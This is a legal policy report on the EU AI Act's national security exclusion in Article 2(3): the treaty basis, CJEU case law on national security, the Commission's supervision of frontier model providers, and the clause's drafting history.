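# The National Security Exclusion in the EU AI Act and Who Is Responsible for Security Threats from Frontier AI in Europe

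## The question and the European Union's division of powers

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act, sets common rules for the AI that companies and public bodies supply or use in the Union's 27 member states. It does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This national security exclusion follows from the EU treaties, which leave national security to each member state. Yet the Act also puts the European Commission, the Union's executive body, in charge of supervising the companies that supply the most capable AI models, and those models can endanger many states at once. If a company sells access to a model that can break into computer networks or help someone make a biological weapon, who in Europe has to act?

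The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats the cyber half of that question as urgent. The Commission wrote in July 2026 that AI already makes attacks on computer networks more automated and sophisticated, and that advanced cyber capabilities "could in the near future be weaponised against our critical infrastructure". It cited research by the UK AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models. In the institute's cybersecurity tests, the length of task that the best models can finish without human help has been doubling over months rather than years. These controlled tests differ considerably from attacks on a defended network that people are monitoring. The plan covers biology in little more than a footnote, which names it as a field where model capabilities keep increasing and where misuse could endanger public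 health and public security. Because the plan is about cybersecurity, this imbalance is not evidence of which danger is greater.

### Conferred powers and the market basis of the AI Act

Under Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union (TEU; European Union, 2016, consolidated text), the Union may act only within the competences, or legal powers to act in a field, that the member states have conferred on it in the treaties. A national parliament, by contrast, can usually legislate on any subject its constitution does not forbid. The member states keep all other competences, and Article 4(2) adds that national security in particular remains the sole responsibility of each of them.

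Article 5 also sets two rules for how the Union uses its powers. Under subsidiarity, it acts in a field it shares with the states only if they cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves and the scale or effects of the action make the Union better placed. Under proportionality, it does no more than the aim requires. Subsidiarity governs only the use of powers the Union already has, so it cannot give the Union a new power over dangerous AI, even though the effects plainly cross borders and the Union may be better placed to handle them.

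Every EU law therefore needs a legal basis, meaning a treaty article that grants the power to make it (EUR-Lex, *The European Union's secondary law*). The AI Act has two, and the main one is Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). This article lets the European Parliament and the Council align national laws to establish the internal market, the area in which goods and services move freely between member states, and to keep it functioning (European Union, 2020, consolidated text). The Union gave its reasons in the third recital, one of the numbered explanations that open the Act: AI systems circulate easily across borders, some states had begun to explore rules of their own, and diverging rules would split the market and leave companies unsure of the law. The second basis is Article 16 TFEU, on personal data, which supports a few rules about police use of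 AI, such as remote biometric identification. When the Union amended the Act in July 2026 through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Union, 2026), it relied on Article 114 again.

Neither article grants a power over security, and the Commission's authority over dangerous models comes from the law on cross-border trade. But market law has always had to deal with unsafe products, and Article 114 requires the Commission to start from a high level of protection when it proposes market rules on health or safety.

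The market basis also means that, where the Act applies, a government worried about a commercial AI product cannot freely write its own product law. According to the Act's first recital, the Act prevents member states from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI systems unless it explicitly authorises them to. Under Article 114, a state that wants to keep a diverging national rule must rely on one of a few permitted grounds and notify the Commission. The Commission normally has six months to approve or reject the rule, which counts as approved if the Commission does not decide in time.

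### The institutions and their legal acts

The Act's own history shows who does what. The Commission, which has a near-monopoly on proposing EU laws, put forward a draft in 2021. The Council, made up of one minister from each national government, settled its position on 6 December 2022, and the directly elected Parliament followed on 14 June 2023. The two reached a deal that December, European Sources Online records, and formally adopted the text the next spring. In the Council a law of this kind needs a qualified majority: at least 55% of the member states, representing at least 65% of the Union's population. A single government can lose that vote. (The European Council, where heads of state and government meet, is a separate institution that sets political direction and makes no laws.)

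The Commission oversees the application of EU law, and its members may not take instructions from any government. Much writing on the AI Act calls the AI Office the supervisor of AI models. The Office is part of the Commission, and under the definitions in Article 3 of the Act, references to the Office mean the Commission.

The Court of Justice of the European Union interprets the treaties and the laws made under them. It hears cases brought by states, institutions, companies or individuals, and it answers questions from national courts. A dispute about the limits of the Union's powers can therefore reach the Court.

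How much any of these bodies can demand depends on the type of document it issues. Article 288 TFEU lists five types (European Union, 2012). A regulation binds in its entirety and applies directly in every member state. The AI Act is a regulation, and legal scholar Nathalie Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* contrasts that choice with the ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations that regulators elsewhere have mostly issued. A directive binds member states to a result but lets them choose the means, so each has to write it into national law. One example is the NIS2 Directive, which sets cybersecurity duties for sectors such as energy and health. In July 2026 the European Commission was still telling member states to transpose and implement the Union's main cybersecurity rules "as a matter of urgency". A decision binds whoever it names,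 such as a single company, while recommendations and opinions are not binding.

A communication is not on the list. The Irish terminology database Gaois defines a *communication from the Commission* as a document that sets out new programmes and policies and has no legal significance. The Action Plan is a communication. Among other things, it announces a blueprint for structured access, in which a provider gives a powerful model only to selected organisations under conditions. The Commission states in the plan that the blueprint will place no new obligations on providers. The phrase "the EU will" in a document of this type is best read as a statement of intent.

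### Models, systems and the frontier

Suppose an American company trains a large language model on a very large amount of text. The model can summarise a contract, write software or answer questions about chemistry, although the company did not train it specifically for any of these tasks. This makes it a general-purpose AI model, which Article 3 defines as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that others can build into many different applications. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, in *General-purpose AI models*, contrasts this with a model that only spots faulty components on a production line.

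The European Commission's published answers about the Act explain that the model needs other parts, such as a user interface, to become an AI system, which is an application that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as text, predictions or decisions. The American company creates one system by adding a chat window to the model. A software firm creates a second by building the same model into a program that drafts hospital discharge letters, and an intelligence service that uses the model to sort intercepted messages has a third. Under the Act, the American company is the provider of the model and the chat system, the software firm is the provider of the letter-writing program it sells under its own name, and the hospital that uses the program is a deployer. The Act has no separate category for AI agents, which take actions as well as producing text. In the Commission's view,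 an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as an AI system.

"Frontier model" is a looser term that does not appear in Article 3. The Commission uses it in the Action Plan for the most advanced AI models available or under development. The closest category in the Act is a general-purpose model with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before it places them on the market, so even the most powerful frontier model in the world could fall outside that definition before its release.

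When the company does release its model in Europe, it does so once for the whole Union. Article 3 defines placing on the market as the first making available "on the Union market", with no separate French or Polish step. The same model is then in products in all 27 member states, with the same capabilities in each. If it helps one user find a way into a widely used email server, the same method works in Lisbon and in Tallinn. An attacker need not be in the country he attacks, or even in the Union. The European Commission says that releasing a model in one jurisdiction can have significant consequences for critical infrastructure across the world. It also notes that companies develop frontier capabilities mainly outside the EU, so most member states have no leading developer at home to summon. Market law also has a gap, because an attacker can use a model that its maker never offered in Europe.

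### Four tasks

Being responsible for a threat from AI can mean quite different jobs. It helps to separate four of them, and aviation illustrates the differences well because the jobs are clearly done by different organisations.

In the Union, an EU agency must certify an airliner's design, and the manufacturer must supply the evidence. Equivalent supervision for AI would require a provider to examine and reduce its model's risks, with penalties if it does not. The Commission has had enforcement powers of this kind over providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

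A supervisor also needs to know what a model can do, and finding out takes a separate skill, which includes running the model against realistic networks to see whether it can break in. It also includes assessing threats by learning which criminals or foreign services are using such models and against whom. Much of that knowledge comes from intelligence work rather than from testing.

Warning and coordination come next. When ash from an Icelandic volcano drifted over Europe in 2010, forecasters could see the cloud, but airlines and national air traffic authorities still had to be told about it and act on the same information. Hospitals and power companies have much the same need when someone discovers a weakness in common software.

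Responding to an attack also takes operational or coercive power. If hijackers seize an airliner, a national air force sends up fighter jets. The agency that certified the airliner's design has no jets and isn't expected to have them. When an attack involves AI, responding may mean restoring a hospital's network, arresting the attackers or seizing their servers.

A legal power to carry out one of these tasks does not give a body the power to carry out the others. "The Commission is responsible for frontier AI" and "national governments are responsible for security" can therefore both be true, provided the first means supervising providers and the second means operational defence, such as sending up jets.

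### State use and threats from the market

The rest of this report depends on distinguishing two meanings of "national security" that are often confused. In the AI Act's exclusion, the term describes the purpose for which someone uses an AI system, whereas in a news story about a dangerous model it describes what is in danger.

The exclusion concerns what states do with AI. The EU AI Act's *Recital 24* explains that it covers systems supplied or used for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the entity carrying out the activity is public or private. An intelligence service using AI to sort intercepted messages is a clear example, but a contractor working for a defence ministry can also be covered. The recital justifies the exclusion on the grounds that national security is the member states' responsibility and that these activities have their own operational needs and national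 rules.

When a criminal group uses the same language model to attack a hospital, by contrast, the danger comes from a product on the market, and the Act partly covers that danger. Providers of the most capable models have duties concerning "systemic risk", a term that Article 3 defines to include reasonably foreseeable harm to public security. The coverage is partial because these duties apply to the model's provider and give the Commission no power to defend the hospital or pursue the attackers.

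A threat to national security is different from a national security purpose, so a model that threatens national security does not fall outside the Act for that reason alone. An attack carried out with a commercial model may be grave enough to threaten the essential functions of a state, and the state's sole responsibility for its national security then applies in full. But the gravity of the attack does not give the attacker's use a national security purpose, and nothing in the exclusion releases the company that put the model on the market from its duties to the Commission.

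## National security and public security in EU law

The member states' sole responsibility for national security comes from one paragraph of the treaties, Article 4(2) TEU. It requires the Union to respect each state's essential functions, such as protecting its territory, public order and national security, and ends: "In particular, national security remains the sole responsibility of each Member State." The treaties do not define national security or specify what "sole responsibility" prevents the Union from doing. The Court of Justice has had to work out both points, mostly in cases about phone records, and none of its leading judgments concerns AI models.

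### Two readings of "sole responsibility"

Several governments have argued that whatever a state does for national security lies outside EU law. They did so in the French and Belgian surveillance cases of 2020, and the Court of Justice of the European Union summarised their position in its judgment. Set out in steps, the argument goes like this:

1. The Union has only the powers that the states conferred on it, and Article 4(2) confirms that they kept national security for themselves.
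2. An intelligence service that protects internal security and territorial integrity performs an essential function of the state, so its work falls within what the states kept.
3. The service often needs a private company's help, for example to obtain phone records, and the company then acts for the same purpose as the service.
4. Purpose decides whether an activity belongs to national security, so EU law applies neither to the service nor to the company.

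The governments had a precedent from 2006, when the Court held that the EU data protection directive then in force did not cover transfers of passenger data to the American authorities for fighting terrorism, even though private airlines made the transfers.

The Court has since settled on a different reading. A state chooses its own security measures, but EU law still binds it where those measures touch something the Union regulates:

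1. Each state defines its essential security interests and decides how to protect them.
2. Sole responsibility for a task does not release a state from the law while it carries out the task. Member states also set their own income taxes, and the Court has long required them to do so in line with EU law.
3. The Union has lawfully regulated many activities that security measures affect, such as the way phone companies handle customer data.
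4. Where the drafters of the treaties wanted security to override the ordinary rules, they wrote specific exceptions, which would have little purpose if a general one already existed.
5. A government that departs from EU rules for the sake of security therefore has to rely on a ground that EU law recognises and show that the measure is necessary.

The governments' argument is weakest when applied to companies rather than intelligence services. Even if "sole" rules out any Union role in running an intelligence service, a phone company's ordinary legal duties do not necessarily end when the service asks for its help. The governments can reply that the Court's reading leaves "sole" with very little meaning, because EU judges end up deciding how much surveillance is proportionate. That complaint is fair, but the word still has some effect, because the Union cannot take over the task and the Court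 gives national security more weight than other public aims when it balances a measure against individual rights. The academic article *National Security and New Forms of Surveillance* still calls the reach of EU law in this area "unclear and convoluted".

### The specific exceptions in Articles 72 and 346

Governments often cite two of the specific exceptions together with Article 4(2), which is broader than either. Article 4(2) is a general statement about who is responsible for national security. It applies across all fields of EU activity and does not describe any particular measure that a state may take contrary to EU rules.

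Under Article 72 TFEU, nothing in the treaty's title on borders, asylum, immigration, and police and judicial cooperation affects member states' responsibilities for law and order and internal security. The article applies only to that title, and the AI Act's rules for model providers rest on internal market law, so Article 72 gives a government little help against them.

Article 346 TFEU allows a member state to withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to the essential interests of its security. A state may also take the measures it considers necessary to protect those interests in the production of, or trade in, arms, munitions and war material. In 1958 the Council listed the products covered, and the measures must not harm competition in goods that are not specifically military. A language model sold to hospitals and law firms fits poorly into the category of war material,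 so the rule on information matters more for AI. If a government's intelligence service learns which foreign agency is using a model against its ministries, the government can cite Article 346 to keep the details from the Commission.

The Court reads such exceptions strictly, as it did in *Commission v Poland, Hungary and Czech Republic* in April 2020. In 2015 the Council had decided to relocate up to 160,000 asylum seekers from Italy and Greece to other member states. Poland and Hungary took in nobody, and the Czech Republic took in twelve people. Poland and Hungary argued that Article 72, read together with Article 4(2), allowed them to set the scheme aside to protect internal security. The Court ruled against all three states and held that a government could not rely on Article 72 simply by mentioning security, but had to prove that it needed the exception. The relocation decisions already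 let a state turn away a person it had reasonable grounds to consider dangerous, but this required it to assess applicants individually, and the governments had refused everyone in advance.

Austria had already lost a similar argument under Article 346 in 2018. It had hired one company to print passports and other secure documents without inviting competing bids, arguing that an open tender would endanger secret information. The Court found that Austria could have imposed confidentiality duties on the bidders instead.

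### Orders to companies and direct state action

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) issued its surveillance judgments on 6 October 2020. One of them, *Privacy International* (C-623/17), was named after the campaign group that brought the case. British ministers had used a 1984 telecoms law to make network operators pass bulk data to the security and intelligence agencies. The data showed who had contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they had said. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about the British agencies, asked the CJEU whether EU law applied to the practice.

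The companion judgment, *CJEU cases 511/18, 512/18 and 520/18* (2020), is named after La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights association. France's Council of State and Belgium's Constitutional Court had each asked the Court of Justice of the European Union about national laws that required telecoms companies to keep this kind of data on all their users for a year.

In both judgments the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the ePrivacy Directive, which protects the confidentiality of electronic communications, applied. In *La Quadrature du Net*, it wrote that a measure's national security purpose alone could not "render EU law inapplicable". It distinguished the 2006 passenger data case because the two directives are worded differently. The old data protection directive excluded data processing for state security no matter who carried it out, whereas the ePrivacy Directive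 excludes only the state's own activities, not those of telecoms companies.

In paragraphs 102 to 104 of *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court distinguished between surveillance that the state carries out itself and surveillance that requires companies to process data. If an intelligence service intercepts a signal with its own antenna, no telecoms company has to process data, so the directive does not apply and the service is bound by its national constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights. A separate EU directive may still apply if the police intercept the signal in a criminal case. If the state instead orders a phone company to keep or hand over its customers' data, EU law covers both the company's activity and the national law that compels it. The Court read the General Data Protection Regulation, the Union's main law on personal data, in a similar way. Its exemption for authorities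 that fight crime and protect public security does not extend to private parties that process data for the same purposes.

By this reasoning, these rules would largely not apply to an agency that runs an AI model on messages it intercepted itself, but they would apply to an order forcing an AI company to store its users' conversations for the agency. Critics argue that the AI Act's exclusion, which can also cover private contractors, departs from this case law.

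Under this distinction, EU law may restrict a government less when it breaks into a phone with spyware than when it asks the phone company for records, because using spyware places no duty on the company. Yet reading someone's phone is usually the greater intrusion. According to *National Security and New Forms of Surveillance*, governments are increasingly buying spyware and data-mining tools from private firms.

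According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary of its rulings, *Judgments in Case C-623/17, Privacy International* (2020), EU law rules out national laws that make companies transmit or retain users' data indiscriminately, whether to fight crime or to protect national security. But a state may temporarily order companies to retain all users' data if it faces a serious and genuine threat to its national security that is present or foreseeable. The order must last no longer than strictly necessary, though the state can renew it. A court or an independent body must be able to review the order.

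National courts have applied the ruling quite differently. The French government asked the Council of State to disregard it, arguing that the Court had exceeded the Union's powers. In April 2021 the Council of State declined, but it reserved the right to set EU rules aside if they left constitutional aims such as public order without effective protection. It also found the threat to France serious enough to justify continued blanket retention for national security, as long as the government regularly reassessed the threat.

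Estonia kept a standing data retention law with no such link to a current threat. In 2026 a Tallinn court ordered the state to pay a businessman and a politician €150,000 each because companies had collected their communications data under that law, according to ERR News' *Estonian state ordered to pay €300,000 over unlawful collection of communications data*. The state had argued that national security and public order justified the collection. The judges accepted that these could justify collecting some people's data, but not everyone's. They also found that officials had kept requesting the data after Estonia's Supreme Court confirmed in 2021 that the law conflicted with EU law.

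### A soldier's guard duty and Huawei's equipment

A Slovenian soldier's pay dispute was a good test of Article 4(2), because few public bodies are closer to the core of national security than an army. The soldier, a former non-commissioned officer, had spent seven days a month on round-the-clock guard duty at his barracks, where he kept watch for part of the time and only had to be available for the rest (Van der Jeught, 2022, *The EU directive on working time and the military*). He wanted the ministry to pay all of it as working time. France, Germany and Spain joined the case alongside Slovenia and the Commission, because the answer would affect how other armies organise their shifts.

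The Court of Justice of the European Union (2021) held that Article 4(2) does not exclude the working hours of military personnel from EU law as a whole. Agence Europe's *Court specifies cases in which the Working Time Directive does not apply* reported that soldiers are not outside the directive "in their entirety and permanently". But the Court exempted initial training, operational training and actual military operations. It also exempted tasks so specialised that soldiers cannot rotate, exceptional emergencies, and cases where rotating staff would inevitably harm military operations. The Court left the Slovenian courts to decide whether the soldier's guard duty was exempt. The soldier's victory was partial in any case, because the directive does not govern pay and Slovenia could pay less for hours when soldiers only had to be available.

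In *Protectus*, a 2024 case about a Slovak company's security clearance, the Court repeated that a national security aim does not by itself exempt a state from EU law. A pending Estonian case raises the same issue for foreign technology. In 2022 Elisa Eesti, a telecoms company, asked for permission to use hardware and software from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei in its 2G to 5G networks. The Estonian authorities judged the equipment high-risk and restricted its use. Elisa sued, and the court in Tallinn referred the case to the Court of Justice.

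In March 2026, Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta, an independent adviser to the Court of Justice of the European Union, argued that states should be able to exclude equipment because its manufacturer endangers national security (*Advocate General’s Opinion in Case C-354/24*, 2026). A court would have to be able to check that the exclusion is proportionate. The authorities could not rely on general suspicion alone and would have to assess the specific equipment, its intended use and the risks.

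MediaLaws' *5G Infrastructure, National Security and EU Constitutionalism* explains that a national licensing rule for network equipment falls within EU law even when the state's motive is national security, because the Union's telecoms code already requires states to make networks secure. Ćapeta classed the rule as a restriction on the freedom to provide networks and services. A state can justify such a restriction on security grounds, and its assessment may consider the country where the manufacturer is based. She accepted that EU judges cannot carry out such technical and political assessments, but the authorities must still give a reasonable explanation for finding a genuine risk. They may also draw on the Union's non-binding assessments of 5G suppliers.

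The Court had not decided the case by September 2026, when Mondaq's *CJEU Advocate General Outlines Strict Safeguards For National Security Exclusions* still described the judgment as forthcoming. The Court often follows its advocates general, but their opinions do not bind it. *Procesul Huawei împotriva statului român a fost suspendat* (Moise, 2026) reported that on 1 July 2026 the Bucharest Court of Appeal suspended Huawei's challenge to its exclusion from Romania's 5G networks until the Court of Justice rules in the case.

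The Estonian case would add guidance on evidence. A second opinion, on a Lithuanian law passed after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, takes a similar approach. The law lets the authorities bar companies from public contracts on national security grounds. According to Mondaq's summary of the opinion, this requires an individual assessment of a real, present and sufficiently serious threat, up-to-date information, periodic review, and judges who can examine the classified material independently. The security body's view may bind the contracting authority if the body meets the basic requirements of EU law.

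Some national systems fall far short of that. Matevžič (2026) writes in *Bukla (C-26/25)* that in Hungary, neither a foreigner facing expulsion on security grounds nor the immigration authority learns why the security agencies consider the person dangerous, yet the agencies' opinion binds the authority. Matevžič works for the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, which has litigated against this system for years. The Court has held since *ZZ* in 2013 that a person excluded from a member state must in any event learn the essence of the grounds.

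If the Court follows Ćapeta, similar rules would probably apply to a government that wanted to keep a foreign AI model out of its telecoms networks. It could act on national security grounds and consider the provider's home country, but it would need evidence about that model and how the networks would use it.

### What counts as a threat to national security

These cases show that EU law can apply to security measures, but a court still has to decide which threats count as threats to national security. The Court defined national security in paragraph 135 of *La Quadrature du Net*, where it said that the states' responsibility for it corresponds to their interest in protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society. This responsibility includes preventing and punishing activities that could seriously destabilise a country's basic constitutional, political,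 economic or social structures, especially those that directly threaten society, the population or the state itself, such as terrorism.

Public security is broader than national security, and the Union also makes laws in this field. The term appears in the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. The Court described it in *Tsakouridis* in 2010, when Germany wanted to expel a Greek citizen convicted of drug dealing. It said that public security can be affected by threats to the functioning of institutions and essential public services, threats to the survival of the population, serious disturbances in foreign relations and risks to military interests. The Court found that drug dealing as part of an organised group could be serious enough to qualify.

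The two definitions overlap a good deal. The Court listed threats to the survival of the population under public security, even though such a threat is as serious as anything in paragraph 135, so subject matter alone can't separate the two.

In paragraph 136 the Court distinguished threats to national security, by their nature and particular seriousness, from the general risk of tensions or disturbances, even serious ones, that affect public security. Under paragraph 137, a state may order blanket retention only if it has sufficiently solid grounds for believing that it faces a threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable.

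The Court tightened this in 2022 in a case about an Irish murderer whom the police had traced partly through phone data. The Commission suggested treating particularly serious crime like a threat to national security. The Court rejected this because even very serious crime is a general and permanent risk in any society, whereas a threat to national security must rest on sufficiently concrete circumstances.

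The classification affects how far a state may go. To protect national security, a state may temporarily require companies to keep location data on the whole population. To fight serious crime or protect public security, it generally has to limit such retention to certain people or places. EU law still applies in both cases when the state gives orders to private companies.

### Three threats from AI

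Routine fraud is the simplest case. A gang uses a language model to write convincing fake bank messages in a dozen languages, then clones a customer's voice to pass a telephone check. This is crime, and under the Court's approach, large losses, a high volume of fraud and the use of AI do not on their own make it a threat to national security. It could become one if it grew large enough to cause a run on the banks, because paragraph 135 also covers a country's economic structures.

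Attacks on hospitals are harder to classify. Suppose criminals use an AI agent to break into a hospital's network, encrypt the patient records and demand a ransom. People could die, and a hospital is an essential public service, so this is plainly a matter of public security. The 2022 ruling counts against treating it as a matter of national security too, since the attackers are criminals who want money. But in May 2021 a criminal ransomware attack led Ireland's public health service to shut down its computer systems across the country, which affected health care nationwide. A government could plausibly argue that an attack of this size directly threatened its population, though a court might not accept that.

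An attack in which a foreign state uses AI agents to shut down a country's power grid fits paragraph 135 best. The attacker is a hostile government, and a long blackout would disrupt the water supply, payments, hospitals and the state's own communications. But the length of the blackout matters. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for only a few hours. A blackout that short might not destabilise a country, although it could give the government solid grounds to expect a worse attack. EU cybersecurity law would still bind the grid operator, however long the blackout lasted.

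People responding to a cyberattack may be unable to tell at first whether it threatens national security or public security. A hospital's technicians see locked screens, and in the first hours they may not know whether a gang or a foreign intelligence service locked them, because a state can hire criminals or imitate them. The nature of the threat depends on who is behind it, which may take months to establish. Its seriousness depends partly on damage that has not happened yet. For example, an AI model may have found a weakness in software that both the hospital and the power company use.

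The Court also designed its test to help judges decide whether a government had good enough reasons for a surveillance measure. Judges have evidence and time to think, which an official lacks when deciding at night whether to call the police, the cybersecurity agency or the intelligence service. Governments also have reasons to prefer one label over the other. Calling an attack a matter of national security can justify more intrusive measures, and Article 346 may let the government withhold information. If it wants practical help from EU bodies, it may be better off describing the same attack as a threat to public security.

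The test also applies to one country at a time. Losing one large power station could endanger a small state with few alternatives but have little effect on Germany. An AI-driven campaign that disabled three hospitals in each of the 27 member states would put 81 hospitals out of action across the Union, but might not destabilise any one state.

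## Article 2(3) of the AI Act: wording and drafting history

Article 2(3) of the AI Act has three sentences. The first protects the powers of the member states. The second excludes systems used for military, defence or national security purposes, and the third extends the exclusion to systems that run outside the Union but produce results for use inside it. The Act defines none of the three purposes. For national security, a court would probably start from the definition in *La Quadrature du Net*.

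### The three sentences

Under the first sentence, the Act does not apply to "areas outside the scope of Union law". This wording adds little, because the Union could not have legislated in those areas anyway, and it does not specify which areas they are. A government cannot use it to exempt all its security work from the Act, since the Court rejected that argument in the surveillance cases.

Under the rest of the sentence, the Act must not "in any event" affect the member states' competences concerning national security, so those competences are protected even in fields where EU law applies. The protection holds whatever type of entity a state entrusts with the work. A government that hires a company to run part of its signals intelligence keeps the same competence as if its own officials did the job. But a rule about the government's powers does not settle whether a particular product has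 to meet the Act's requirements.

The second sentence of Article 2(3) excludes AI systems that serve "exclusively" military, defence or national security purposes. It applies whether someone places the system on the market, puts it into service or simply uses it, modified or not. A company that offers targeting software to armies places it on the market. An intelligence service that writes its own program for sorting messages puts it into service, even though nobody has sold it. An army that buys an ordinary translation program uses it, whether or not it adapts the program first.

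The word "exclusively" is the main limit on the exclusion. The sentence's opening words, "where and in so far", also suggest that the exclusion can apply to one use of a product and not to another. A translation program can be outside the Act when the army uses it and inside when a hospital does. Products sold for both kinds of purpose are harder to classify. The exclusion does not list police work, and Article 3 defines law enforcement to include preventing threats to public security.

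The third sentence is there because the Act also applies to providers and deployers outside the Union if the output of their AI system is used in the Union. That rule stops European companies from avoiding the Act by having the work done elsewhere. Suppose an American company uses an AI system in Virginia to analyse satellite images and sends a list of suspected missile sites to Polish military intelligence. The company has not supplied an AI system in the Union, but it could still have had duties under the Act because Poland uses the output there. The third sentence exempts the company because Poland uses the list exclusively for a military purpose.

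The second and third sentences both apply "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities". In *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments*, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law asked whether an early draft would cover a system that a private company develops on its own initiative to sell to states for military purposes only. The final wording appears to exclude such a system, because the second sentence depends on the system's purpose and does not require a member state to have entrusted the company with anything.

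### The reasons in Recital 24

Recital 24 of the EU AI Act bases both the military and defence exclusion and the national security exclusion on Article 4(2) TEU, but gives a further justification for each. For military and defence purposes, it adds that the defence policies of the member states and the Union are subject to public international law, which it calls "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force and in other military activities. For national security, it cites operational needs and existing national rules.

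The law that is supposed to take the Act's place differs between military and intelligence uses. Soldiers who use AI to choose targets have to follow treaties such as the Geneva Conventions, while intelligence officers who use it to choose whom to watch have to follow their own country's law.

How well that works depends on the country. Constantino and van der Linden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, describe the Dutch intelligence and security services act of 2017, which requires accurate and complete data and trustworthy algorithms. They compare these duties to the AI Act's rules on human oversight and accuracy, so a Dutch service exempt from the Act may have much the same obligations as if the Act applied. They doubt that this holds in states whose services have a record of questionable practices. Article 2(3) applies the exclusion whether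 or not a state has such rules. For military uses, they point out that international humanitarian law is often enforced years after the harm, if at all.

### From the 2021 proposal to the final text

The exclusion grew during the negotiations, mostly in the Council.

| Version | Excluded purposes | "Exclusively" | Private entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | Military | Yes | Not mentioned |
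| Slovenian presidency's compromise, 2021 | Military and national security | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Council's general approach, December 2022 | Military, defence and national security, plus activities outside EU law | No | Covered |
| Final Act, 2024 | Military, defence and national security | Yes | Covered |

The Commission's draft contained a narrow exclusion and an equally narrow justification for it. Its recital, as quoted by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, excluded military AI where its use fell under the Union's common foreign and security policy. Slovenia, which held the Council's rotating presidency in the second half of 2021, added national security to the article when it drafted the first compromise among the governments. The only reason given in the Slovenian text was that national security is the member states' sole responsibility under Article 4(2) of the Treaty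 on European Union.

The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) describes how France and then the Czech Republic took over the drafting. France presented the first complete compromise text on 17 June 2022, and the Czech presidency revised it several times that autumn. On 18 November the member states' ambassadors unanimously agreed to send the revised text to ministers, who adopted it in December as the Council's general approach, its position for the talks with Parliament.

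That version was the widest. It excluded systems used for activities "concerning military, defence or national security", without requiring that this be their exclusive purpose. Its recital also gave fuller reasons for the exclusion, which Recital 24 of the final Act repeats almost word for word. This is why the opening sentence of Recital 24 lacks the word "exclusively", although Article 2(3) contains it. The article prevails if the two conflict, because under the Court's settled case law a recital cannot override the provision it introduces.

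Parliament's position of June 2023 contained no exclusion for national security. In November 2023, ANSA's *Uphill road in negotiations on European AI rules* listed national security among the obstacles to a deal and reported that governments were asking for broad derogations from Parliament's more restrictive approach. The issue was still unresolved when the negotiators broke off their first long session in December, according to IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations*.

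The two sides announced a deal on 9 December 2023, but accounts from those days do not quite match the final article. According to eucrim's *Spotlight AI Act*, the Act would exclude systems used exclusively for military or defence purposes. The summary did not list national security as an excluded purpose, but said the Act would not affect the states' competences in that area. GMF's *A Deal on the EU's AI Act* described a national security exemption that included external contractors. These accounts probably differ from the final article because the text was unfinished. Luca Bertuzzi, who covered the talks for the news site Euractiv, said in Tech Policy Press' *Europe Advances its AI Act* that some articles had no agreed text yet and that he expected at least four more weeks of technical work.

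The final text kept the Council's three purposes and its coverage of private entities, but it also restored "exclusively", a limit from the Commission's original draft. The word was probably a concession to Parliament. Constantino and van der Linden suggest that the Commission was trying to avoid legal challenges from member states over national security. That explanation fits the drafts poorly, since the Commission had originally proposed no exclusion for national security.

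The Digital Omnibus, published in 2026 as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, left Article 2(3) unchanged. In that article, it replaced paragraph 2, on products that other EU laws regulate, and paragraph 7, on data protection. It also added paragraph 13, which lets the Commission limit requirements for certain high-risk products where other EU laws already give equivalent protection. The Omnibus banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Because Article 2(3) takes a system out of the whole Act, these new bans do not apply to excluded systems.

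### Which governments pressed for the wider wording

The formal record does not show which member state led the push for the exemptions. The ambassadors were unanimous, and Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* attributed the exemptions only to "a number of Member States". Germany put a statement in the minutes, available in Danish in the Council of the EU's *Forslag til Europa-Parlamentets og Rådets forordning om harmoniserede regler for kunstig intelligens* (2022). In it, Germany supported the text and asked for improvements, referring to its earlier written comments, but did not mention national security.

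IAPP reported that EU countries "led by France" wanted a broad exemption, and Tech Policy Press and CEPA's *Landmark AI Deal* gave similar accounts. All three may rely on a single source, Bertuzzi. IAPP quoted him, Tech Policy Press interviewed him, and CEPA's wording is nearly identical to the passage IAPP quoted.

Investigate Europe's *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (January 2025) provides better evidence. Its reporters analysed more than 100 documents from the ambassadors' closed meetings and spoke to people who attended. According to the minutes of 18 November 2022, France wanted to keep the exclusion at all costs. This supports the claim that France pushed hardest, but every other government accepted the text the same day, so France was defending a position the whole Council was prepared to adopt.

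There is less evidence about other governments' positions. EUobserver reported from Council documents that France, Italy and Greece were among seven governments that wanted the European Media Freedom Act to include broader national security wording, which would have permitted spyware against journalists. This makes it plausible that Italy and Greece also favoured a wide exclusion in the AI Act, but does not prove it. The campaign by France, Germany and Italy in November 2023 does not prove it either, because it concerned a different issue, binding rules for what negotiators then called foundation models, which the three governments opposed.

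### The conflict with *La Quadrature du Net*

The legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou makes the most direct legal challenge to the clause in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024). She reads *La Quadrature du Net* as limiting the national security exception to government activity that involves no private company. Article 2(3) does not make that distinction, because it excludes a contractor's system on the same terms as an intelligence service's own. In her view, the Court's case law is part of EU primary law, as the treaties are, and so "arguably" overrides the Act.

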